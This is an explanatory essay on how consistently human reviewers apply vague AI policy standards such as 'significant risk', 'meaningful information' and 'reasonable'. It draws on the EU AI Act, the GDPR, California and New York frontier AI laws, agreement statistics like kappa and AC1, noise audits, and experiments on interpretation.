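# Inter-rater reliability of human judgments applying vague AI safety standards

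## Vague standards in AI policy and how agreement between reviewers is measured

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same cases the same ratings. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education have measured it for decades. It now matters in AI policy too, because AI laws and company safety policies use phrases such as "significant risk" and "meaningful information", and somebody has to decide whether a particular system meets these standards. If two competent reviewers apply the same wording to the same file and reach opposite conclusions, a company's duties depend partly on which reviewer handles its case. Direct measurements under AI policy standards are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from comparable tasks in older fields.

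A dispute in Austria required such a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had scored her as a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The question was whether this counted as meaningful information.

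According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority then ordered the company to disclose more. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law by withholding meaningful information, or at least by failing to justify withholding it. The customer asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. Another court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals behind those values.

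Officials applied the same phrase to the same disclosure and disagreed about whether it was enough. The bodies had different jobs, and a claim of trade secrecy complicated the matter. This one case can't show how often reviewers disagree. Measuring that requires many cases and reviewers who decide them independently.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that they differ in when their content is decided. Legislators decide the content of a rule before people act, but they leave much of a standard's content to whoever judges the act afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides after the fact what counts as excessive.

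Kaplow's analysis was mostly about cost. Legislators bear the cost of a rule once, when they work out its content, whereas the cost of a standard falls on everyone who later has to predict or decide how it applies. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs constantly in similar form, like driving, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) looks more like the second kind, because it has few developers and its products change every few months. On this reasoning, the vagueness of AI law is at least partly defensible. But until a court or regulator settles a point, each reviewer has to work out the missing content alone, and reviewers may well reach different answers.

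Vague standards also have a problem that better drafting cannot remove. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in *Verifiability* (1945) for the possibility that a case will turn up which nobody had in mind when a word's meaning settled. One of his examples was a cat that grows to a gigantic size, which may or may not still count as a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "heap", which more precise definitions can reduce. No definition can eliminate open texture, because no one can list all future cases.

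H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers a family car, but it could be read either way for a toy car with an electric motor, so an official has to choose. Hart's point applies to rules as well as standards, since even a word that seems definite, like "vehicle", has unclear cases.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new law on frontier models, combines numerical rules with vague standards. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anyone with the figures can check both thresholds, but the count of operations has to include computing spent on "other material modifications" to an existing model, and deciding which modifications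 are "material" takes judgment.

### The wording, and who applies it

The central vague phrase in European AI law is in Article 6 of the EU AI Act. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI in an annex, such as sifting job applications or scoring credit, and labels systems for those uses high-risk by default. A listed system is exempt from this label if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons". A system can meet this test, for instance, by "not materially" influencing the outcome of a decision, but "materially" is also vague. A later section covers the conditions in the Act that narrow the exemption. These provisions apply from 2 December 2027.

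The provider applies the test first. It documents its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. For some systems, including those built into very large online platforms, the European Commission's AI Office acts in place of a national authority.

Later parts of the Act contain similar language. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, includes the requirement that the remaining risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable". The clause does not specify who judges this. The legal scholar Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Developers make the first choices, and he expects standards bodies and regulators to develop metrics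 and acceptable levels over time.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in its July 2026 amendments, partly because guidance and technical standards were late. In the preamble, it cited the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member States" as one reason to supply them, but did not estimate how large that divergence might be.

The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" (as the Court of Justice quoted it in February 2025) is applied in the same order, first by the company, then by the data protection authority, and then by the courts. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises its reading of the phrase. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough.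 It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court's interpretation narrows the standard, so a company that sends only a formula now fails to meet it. But the interpretation is also open-ended, because it requires an explanation to be "sufficiently concise and intelligible", and the Court left the Austrian court to decide the dispute itself. Interpretation of this kind settles some unclear cases, but reviewers can still disagree about the rest.

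California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both frontier AI laws, use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large property damage. New York's text sets the property figure at more than one billion dollars from a single incident.

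The numbers in this definition are less helpful than they look, because reviewers will disagree about the wording around them. They will disagree about whether deaths that have not happened are foreseeable, how probable those deaths must be to count as material, and how much the model has to add before it contributes materially. The definition gives no probability to guide these judgments.

New York's Act has other vague terms. One branch of the definition covers a model that commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but this rule depends on a standard, because the period starts when they learn facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A false statement about catastrophic risk does not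 break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

California and New York also let the developer make the first judgment about what reporting schedule is reasonable. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The developer is therefore, at least initially, the only judge of whether its schedule is reasonable. New York has nearly the same clause but adds a second reader, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that must agree to the schedule.

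*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, puts the law's maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, so New York's reviewers have yet to apply its standards.

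### Reliability and validity

Reviewers can agree with each other (reliability) without being right (validity). For example, two reviewers who approve every system will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong about any system that is dangerous. A company could easily end up in this position by training its staff to apply an interpretation of "significant risk" that no regulator shares.

If each system has a correct classification, disagreement between reviewers implies a minimum error rate. Suppose two reviewers classify the same 100 systems and disagree on 20. At least one of them must be wrong about each of those 20, so they made at least 20 errors in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 10%. Low agreement is therefore informative even when nobody can check the decisions against the truth. High agreement, however, does not show that the decisions are correct. People dispute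 whether some vague standards have correct answers, and a later section discusses when disagreement is an error.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between reviewers is percent agreement, the share of cases they rate the same way. Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 AI systems. Both flag 15 as high-risk, each flags another 10 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 65. They agree on 80 of the 100 systems (15 plus 65), so percent agreement is 80%.

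Part of that is luck. Each reviewer flagged 25 systems. If they had flagged at random at that rate, both would have flagged a given system with probability 0.25 × 0.25, and both would have passed it with probability 0.75 × 0.75. Together that makes 62.5% agreement from two people who might as well not have read the files. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

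Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.47, which means the reviewers' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

High-risk systems are probably rare in many real pools. If both reviewers flag 2 systems out of 100, each flags 5 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 88, agreement rises to 90%. But because each reviewer passes 93 systems, chance alone would produce 87% agreement, and kappa drops to 0.23. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

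The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid it. The formula has the same shape as kappa's, with a different estimate of chance. For two categories, with π as the average share of cases that the reviewers put in one of them:

$$AC1 = \frac{p_o - p_e'}{1 - p_e'}, \qquad p_e' = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

Gwet's formula for chance agreement assumes that reviewers guess only on cases they find hard. Gwet estimated the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), which is largest when reviewers split the cases evenly between the two categories and shrinks as one category becomes more common. Guesses on a two-way choice match half the time, so chance agreement is half that share, or 2π(1 − π). In the rare-risk pool, where π is 0.07, chance agreement is 13%, and AC1 is 0.89.

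When both reviewers flag systems as high-risk at the same rate, the chance-agreement terms of kappa and AC1 add up to one. As high-risk systems become rarer, kappa's term approaches one and AC1's approaches zero. The two statistics therefore differ most when few systems are high-risk, as tends to be the case in safety review.

Studies discussed in later sections also use Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss's kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings. It can also count "low" against "high" as a worse mismatch than "low" against "medium", which is useful for risk scales.

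For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the cases themselves:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{cases}}{\sigma^2_{cases} + \sigma^2_{reviewers} + \sigma^2_{residual}}$$

One version of the ICC leaves the reviewer variance term out of the denominator, so two reviewers get a perfect result even if one scores every system exactly two points above the other. This version is fine for ranking systems, but it is misleading when the scores are used to decide which systems cross a fixed threshold.

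| | High-risk common | High-risk rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag / one alone / other alone / neither | 15 / 10 / 10 / 65 | 2 / 5 / 5 / 88 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 37.5% | 13.0% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| If one reviewer flags a system, chance the other does | 60% | 29% |

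A regulated company would probably care most about the bottom row. When high-risk systems are rare and one reviewer flags a system, there is a 29% chance that the other flags it too. The AC1 of 0.89 accurately describes agreement across the whole pool, most of which is easy, but it obscures how often the reviewers disagree about the systems the law exists to catch. Kappa's fall reflects that disagreement, whether or not it counts as a paradox. For a standard meant to find a few dangerous cases, reporting AC1 alone would overstate the reviewers' reliability.

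### The same effect in real data

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a large recent example, though its scientists judged the quality of peer reviews, a task that is only comparable to applying an AI policy standard. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and AI models wrote the others. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, producing 908 double ratings. The raters had written guidelines but no training session.

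The two scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. On the 568 criticisms from human reviewers, they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. One could therefore use the same data to report that they barely beat chance, based on kappa, or that they agreed almost perfectly, based on AC1.

The results for criticisms written by AI models help to decide between the two readings. Agreement on these was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, both close to the values for human criticisms, but kappa was 0.47. A calculation from the published figures suggests why. If the two scientists rejected items at about the same rate, each rejected roughly one human criticism in ten, and when one rejected a human criticism, the other also rejected it only about a fifth of the time. For AI criticisms, the other did so slightly more than half the time. The scientists therefore agreed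 much better on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were, and of the three measures only kappa reflects this difference.

The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Kim and colleagues also had the scientists rate the significance of each correct criticism on a three-level scale, and rate whether those judged significant or marginally significant had sufficient evidence.

| Judgment (human and AI items together) | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
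|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significant | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficient evidence | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists were least reliable on significance when measured by AC1, but most reliable when measured by kappa. Kim and colleagues made AC1 their main measure and concluded that significance is the most subjective of the three. That seems reasonable, although significance had three options instead of two, and some of the drop in raw agreement comes from that extra option. Still, experts given a written definition of "significant" and papers from their own field chose the same level only three times in five.

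### Why the cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often translate these numbers into words, usually with a scale from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. On that scale, kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive them from the consequences of disagreement in any field.

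Other conventions are stricter. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, advised relying only on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.80. In the example where high-risk systems are common, the reviewers score 0.47 on both kappa and alpha. That counts as "moderate" agreement on the more lenient scale but is too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

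The labels also depend on which statistic is used. Kim and colleagues apply the Landis and Koch labels to both kappa and AC1, and agreement on the same judgments of human criticisms is "slight" under one and "almost perfect" under the other. Reporting the full table of counts is more informative, because readers can calculate whatever matters for the decision. How much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A kappa of 0.6 may be tolerable for a first screen that a second reviewer checks, but alarming for a final decision to release a dangerous model.

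### Level, pattern and occasion differences

Reviewers can disagree for different reasons, which a single agreement figure does not distinguish. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise, or unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same, into three kinds. A level difference means that one reviewer is stricter than another across all cases. A pattern difference means that reviewers rank the cases differently. For example, one may worry most about hiring software and another about medical chatbots, even if they are equally strict on average. An occasion difference means that the same reviewer would decide the same case differently on another day.

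The same summary statistics can describe different kinds of disagreement. In the original example of 100 systems, each reviewer alone flagged 10. They were equally strict, so none of their disagreement was a level difference. If instead the first reviewer alone flagged 20 and the second alone flagged none, with 15 flagged by both and 65 by neither, agreement would still be 80% and AC1 would still be 0.68. Kappa would barely move, from 0.47 to 0.49. But the strict reviewer would now flag everything the lenient one flags. They may well rank the systems in the same order and differ only about where "significant" begins. A regulator could fix that by telling them where to draw the line, but this would do little for two reviewers who worry about different things.

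Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose measuring disagreement between reviewers with a noise audit. An organisation gives the same realistic cases to several of its reviewers, who decide them independently, and then compares their answers. The organisation doesn't need to know the correct answers, which makes the method attractive for vague standards, where the correct answers are usually in dispute.

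Their example from criminal justice is a study published in 1981, in which 208 US federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and proposed sentences. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to send the offender to prison in only 3 of the 16. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average over the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein broke the variation down with a formula in which the squared components add up:

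$$\text{total noise}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2$$

The sentences judges gave for a single case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Differences in general severity accounted for 2.4 years and differences in pattern for another 2.4 (the squares add, not the figures themselves). Replacing every harsh or lenient judge with one of average severity would therefore have removed only half the variance. Each judge saw each case once, so the pattern figure also includes any occasion differences. To separate the two, an auditor has to give the same reviewer the same case again, preferably after the reviewer has forgotten it.

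The judges read short written summaries and had no defendant in front of them, so the figures may not apply exactly to real courtrooms. Audits on live cases are possible but expensive. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS effectively ran one in 2014 and another in 2021, sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that in both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

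## Experiments on how people read "reasonable", "likely" and similar words

When two reviewers disagree about a real file, it is hard to tell whether they read the standard differently or the evidence differently. Psychologists and legal scholars have tried to separate the two by giving everyone the same short story, or no story, and asking how a word applies. Their experiments did not use AI policy standards, but "reasonable" appears in both California's and New York's frontier AI laws, and risk assessments often use words like "likely".

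### What people count as reasonable

Lawyers have long disputed whether reasonable conduct is what people usually do or what they ought to do. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) tested how ordinary Americans use the word by asking them for numbers. In the experiment closest to legal practice, 217 people recruited online answered 13 questions, such as how many weeks a person should wait for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average quantity, a second gave the ideal quantity and a third the reasonable quantity. A fourth group gave the "legally reasonable" quantity after reading a short explanation of how jurors use the term.

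| Mean answer | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks' wait before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features (%) | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 18.5 |

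The reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 questions, and so did the legally reasonable quantity. In two smaller experiments on 20 mostly everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day and money cheated on taxes, the same pattern held for 17 quantities in one and 18 in the other. A quantity would fit the pattern by chance about a third of the time. Tobia concluded that people treat "reasonable" as a blend of what is usual and what is ideal.

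The evidence for the "usual" half of the blend is sometimes thin. On the 13 legal questions, the ideal alone predicted the answers of people who had not read the explanation about jurors almost as well as the ideal and the average together. The carmaker question, the closest to AI safety, also gave an odd result. The reasonable share of profits was well above the ideal share, but the legally reasonable share fell between the average and the ideal. The explanation about jurors may have changed how people answered, or the groups, of roughly 50 people each, may have differed by chance.

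If Tobia is right, a standard of reasonable care depends partly on what the industry already does. A reviewer who thinks most AI developers test their models for months will require more testing than a reviewer who thinks they test for a week, even if both reason in the same way and have the same ideal.

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) put 33 of these questions to 2,351 people in ten countries and found a similar pattern in most of them. In nine countries, the median legally reasonable answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85% of questions. In India it did so on only 30%, no better than chance. Counting answers that equalled the average or the ideal makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Without them, Lithuania also drops to just under half of the questions.

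The numbers differed a lot between countries. Italians thought 20 loud events a year was reasonable and Americans thought 10, but Italians also gave higher figures for the average (30 against 12) and the ideal (12 against 6). Germans wanted 48 hours' notice from a landlord, and Americans wanted 24. Some samples were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth or for course credit, so these gaps may not be purely national. Still, people can apparently share a concept and disagree considerably about what it requires.

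All of these figures are group means or medians, which do not measure agreement between individuals. A mean wait of 11 weeks could come from everybody answering 11, or from half answering 2 and half answering 20. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg asked 50 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the "reasonable person" in a legal case should share particular traits of the defendant. In one case a woman had shot her abusive husband, and participants rated whether jurors should imagine a reasonable woman. Across all the cases, the mean was 55 for demographic traits and 52 for traits of personality or taste, though many individual answers were close to 0 or 100. Some of that spread comes from differences between the traits, but an average near 50 clearly did not mean that most people were undecided.

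### Readers who think everyone agrees with them

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, measured how individuals split over "pollution" and "earth movement", two terms that are common in insurance contracts and that courts have interpreted inconsistently. They gave one of two short stories to each of 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and 64 judges at a conference. In one story, workers at a sandblasting firm inhale contaminated sand and develop a lung disease, and the reader decides whether "pollution" caused the injury. In the other, a ski resort's dynamite shakes a neighbour's house, and the reader decides whether "earth movement" caused the damage. After answering, each participant guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

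| | Yes | No | Can't decide | Chance that two readers match | Mean overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, "pollution" | 45% | 42% | 13% | 38% | 19 points |
| Laypeople, "earth movement" | 40% | 40% | 20% | 35% | 24 points |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12% | 61% | 27% | 44% | 26 points |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 23% | 71% | 6% | 54% | 15 points |

The fifth column is calculated from the published counts, with "can't decide" treated as an answer. The judges agreed with each other more than the laypeople did, but two judges picked at random would have given the same answer only about half the time.

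Most participants thought they were in the majority, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. Laypeople who saw pollution in the first story guessed that 61% of others would agree with them, and those who saw none guessed 63%. The bias did not depend on sympathy for either side. Half the laypeople read a version in which "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and half read one in which "yes" meant that it did not. The version they read had little effect on their answers or guesses.

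The judges' guesses about earth movement are the most worrying result for anyone who manages reviewers. The 22 judges who answered "no" guessed that 72.5% of judges would agree with them, and 71% did. The seven who answered "yes" guessed 71%, but only 23% did. Judges in the minority expected about as much agreement as judges in the majority, so they could not tell from their sense of consensus which group they were in.

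Solan and colleagues tested only two terms. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) tested 25 terms from consumer insurance with 1,380 people. On cases designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement by about 15 points on average. The bias varied considerably between cases, and where nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes slightly underestimated the consensus.

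These policies also came with definitions, which did not always help. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the story, a wind above that speed drives waves into a house, and the waves damage the roof. The speed threshold doesn't resolve whether the damage came "from" the wind. Similarly, the figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk don't resolve doubts about what caused the harm.

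Waldon and colleagues also misjudged one set of cases they wrote themselves. They expected most people to say that the policy did not apply, but only 72% of answers matched that expectation. They suggested that they had probably shown some false consensus themselves. People who draft safety standards could easily make the same mistake when deciding which cases are too obvious to need an example.

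False consensus can hide disagreement from an organisation for years. Suppose a company has ten safety reviewers and sends each file to only one of them. The outcome of a borderline case then depends on which reviewer gets it, but a reviewer who believes the other nine would agree has no reason to mark the file as doubtful or ask for a second opinion. The company therefore has no conflicting decisions on record, and if managers ask whether the standard is clear, most reviewers will sincerely say yes.

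Asking reviewers to flag the cases they feel unsure about would catch only some of this. Of the 60 laypeople who answered the pollution question, 54 were at least moderately confident. Warnings don't seem to help much either. Solan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which telling students about false consensus bias had no significant effect on their estimates.

Judges can find wording clear even when they know other courts have read it differently. In a 1992 case that Solan and colleagues discuss, a company argued that a pollution clause must be ambiguous because courts elsewhere had read it differently. The appeals court said it had to judge the wording for itself, and found it clear. Solan and colleagues think judges should take such conflicts much more seriously as a sign of ambiguity. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*,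 go further, proposing to settle contract disputes by surveying the public and adopting the majority's reading. A bare majority of laypeople seems a poor authority on a technical safety standard, but a survey would at least show that readers disagree. A noise audit shows disagreement among the reviewers themselves.

### Words for probability

With probability words, researchers can ask each reader for a number and compare the answers directly. In a classic case from March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but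 the official had assumed the odds were much lower.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 to about 80 to 20, even though they had discussed the evidence together and approved the sentence. They had agreed on the wording while differing fourfold on the probability, and they might never have discovered this without a chance conversation.

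Kent drew up a chart that gave each phrase a range. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues liked the chart, but others ignored it or thought it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on an official vocabulary. Wark surveyed intelligence readers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

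The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, adopted fixed definitions. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested whether laypeople in 24 countries read the terms that way. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave their best estimate of the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

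Participants generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the word raised the share of people who read the terms as the IPCC meant them from 27% to 40%, according to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a FERN news item on the study. That is a gain in validity, since it compares readers with the official definition and not with each other. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the range of values for each term also shrank across all the samples and languages, but gives no figure for how much.

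Most readings still fell outside the range, even when it was printed in the same sentence. Budescu attributes this at least partly to the definitions, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much more extreme than ordinary usage. He and other colleagues worked out new cut-offs from the way Americans use the four terms, then applied them to answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of the answers fitted the new cut-offs, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain may be mechanical, because a wider range includes more answers whatever people think the term means.

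The participants were members of the public, and trained reviewers would presumably do better. But a company that gives "likely" or "significant" an unusual technical meaning should expect some staff to revert to the ordinary meaning, even with the definition in front of them.

### "Meaningful" human review

None of the experiments above tested "meaningful", although human involvement in an automated decision often counts only if it is "meaningful". In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR, European data protection authorities say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

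This settles some cases. An employee who cannot overrule the system does not provide meaningful review, however carefully she reads the file. The answer is less clear for a loan officer who has full authority but spends 40 seconds on each application and overrules the system once in 200 cases. One reviewer may take the low override rate as a sign that the system works well, and another as a sign that the officer approves whatever it recommends. The guidelines specify what reviewers should look at but not how much attention is enough. Only a noise audit would show whether the guidelines produce agreement.

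### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In testing, it gave dangerous advice about doses in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. Two reviewers disagree about whether its safeguards are "reasonable". They could disagree for at least three reasons.

Two reviewers may have different cut-offs on the same scale. Both look at the rate of dangerous answers, but one accepts up to 5 in 10,000 and the other only 1 in 10,000. Kent's board had this problem with the odds of an attack. An agreed number would largely fix the problem if reviewers used it.

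The two reviewers may also be using different scales, one comparing the company's safeguards with those of other medical chatbots and the other asking whether further precautions would cost less than the harm they prevent. Tobia and colleagues describe experiments by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger in which laypeople judged whether a defendant had been negligent. Their judgments depended on whether 10% or 90% of other people would have taken a precaution, but not on whether the precaution was worth its cost. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied a purely economic test. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, 40% thought efficiency should generally inform what counts as reasonable and 56% thought it should not. Agreeing on an error rate would not reconcile reviewers who use different scales.

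Finally, they may have made different assumptions about missing facts. The file leaves out whether a pharmacist checks the chatbot's answers before patients see them. One reviewer assumes a pharmacist does and passes the system, while the other assumes the opposite and fails it. They might agree at once if the company told them. Jurors face a similar gap when they imagine a reasonable person "in the defendant's situation", because they must decide which parts of the situation to keep. Wu and colleagues found that people mostly kept the defendant's normal traits and changed abnormal actions that the defendant could control.

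Reviewers who otherwise think alike can also disagree when only some of them know the outcome. Tobia and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors assessed how therapists had handled a potentially dangerous patient. When told that the patient had later become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when told that no violence had followed. A company and a regulator could disagree about a chatbot for the same reason, since the company usually assesses it before release and the regulator may first review it after a patient has been poisoned.

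Different cut-offs produce level differences. Different scales and assumptions tend to produce pattern differences, because they change which systems look worst. However, a reviewer who always assumes the worst about missing facts will also be stricter overall. A verdict of "reasonable" or "unreasonable" doesn't show whether reviewers differ in their cut-offs, scales or assumptions. Solan and colleagues collected only a yes, a no or a "can't decide" on each story, so their results show that readers disagreed about "pollution" but not why. To find out why reviewers disagree, an auditor would have to ask them what they measured, where they drew the line and what they assumed, or supply the missing fact and see whether the disagreement disappears.

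## The EU AI Act's test of "significant risk of harm"

A reviewer classifying a system under the EU AI Act has to answer several questions before judging whether it poses a "significant risk of harm", and two reviewers can disagree on any of them. One reviewer may decide that the software is too simple to count as AI, or that its maker never intended it for hiring, and so never consider how risky it is.

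The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets each question. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

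### The questions in order

The reviewer first asks whether the software is an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner point out in *Self-Service or Not?* (2025) that the Commission did not define that term. Reviewers could easily disagree about whether a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales is an AI system.

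The reviewer next determines the system's intended purpose, because the class depends on the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot. If the provider presents the chatbot as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of its purpose. A line in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. The reviewer may therefore have to weigh a disclaimer about hiring against a demonstration video in which the chatbot ranks CVs.

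An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a "safety component" of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

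The difficulty is deciding where the product ends. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, describes a smartphone app that uses the phone's sensors to predict when a lift needs maintenance. The app isn't part of the lift, but somebody could get hurt if the app misses a fault. appliedAI also asks whether an AI system with a safety function still counts as a safety component when backup systems would take over if it failed.

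The second route runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Each area has a closed list of uses, and the reviewer asks whether the system's purpose matches one. A system that matches a listed use still matches if a person checks its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for.

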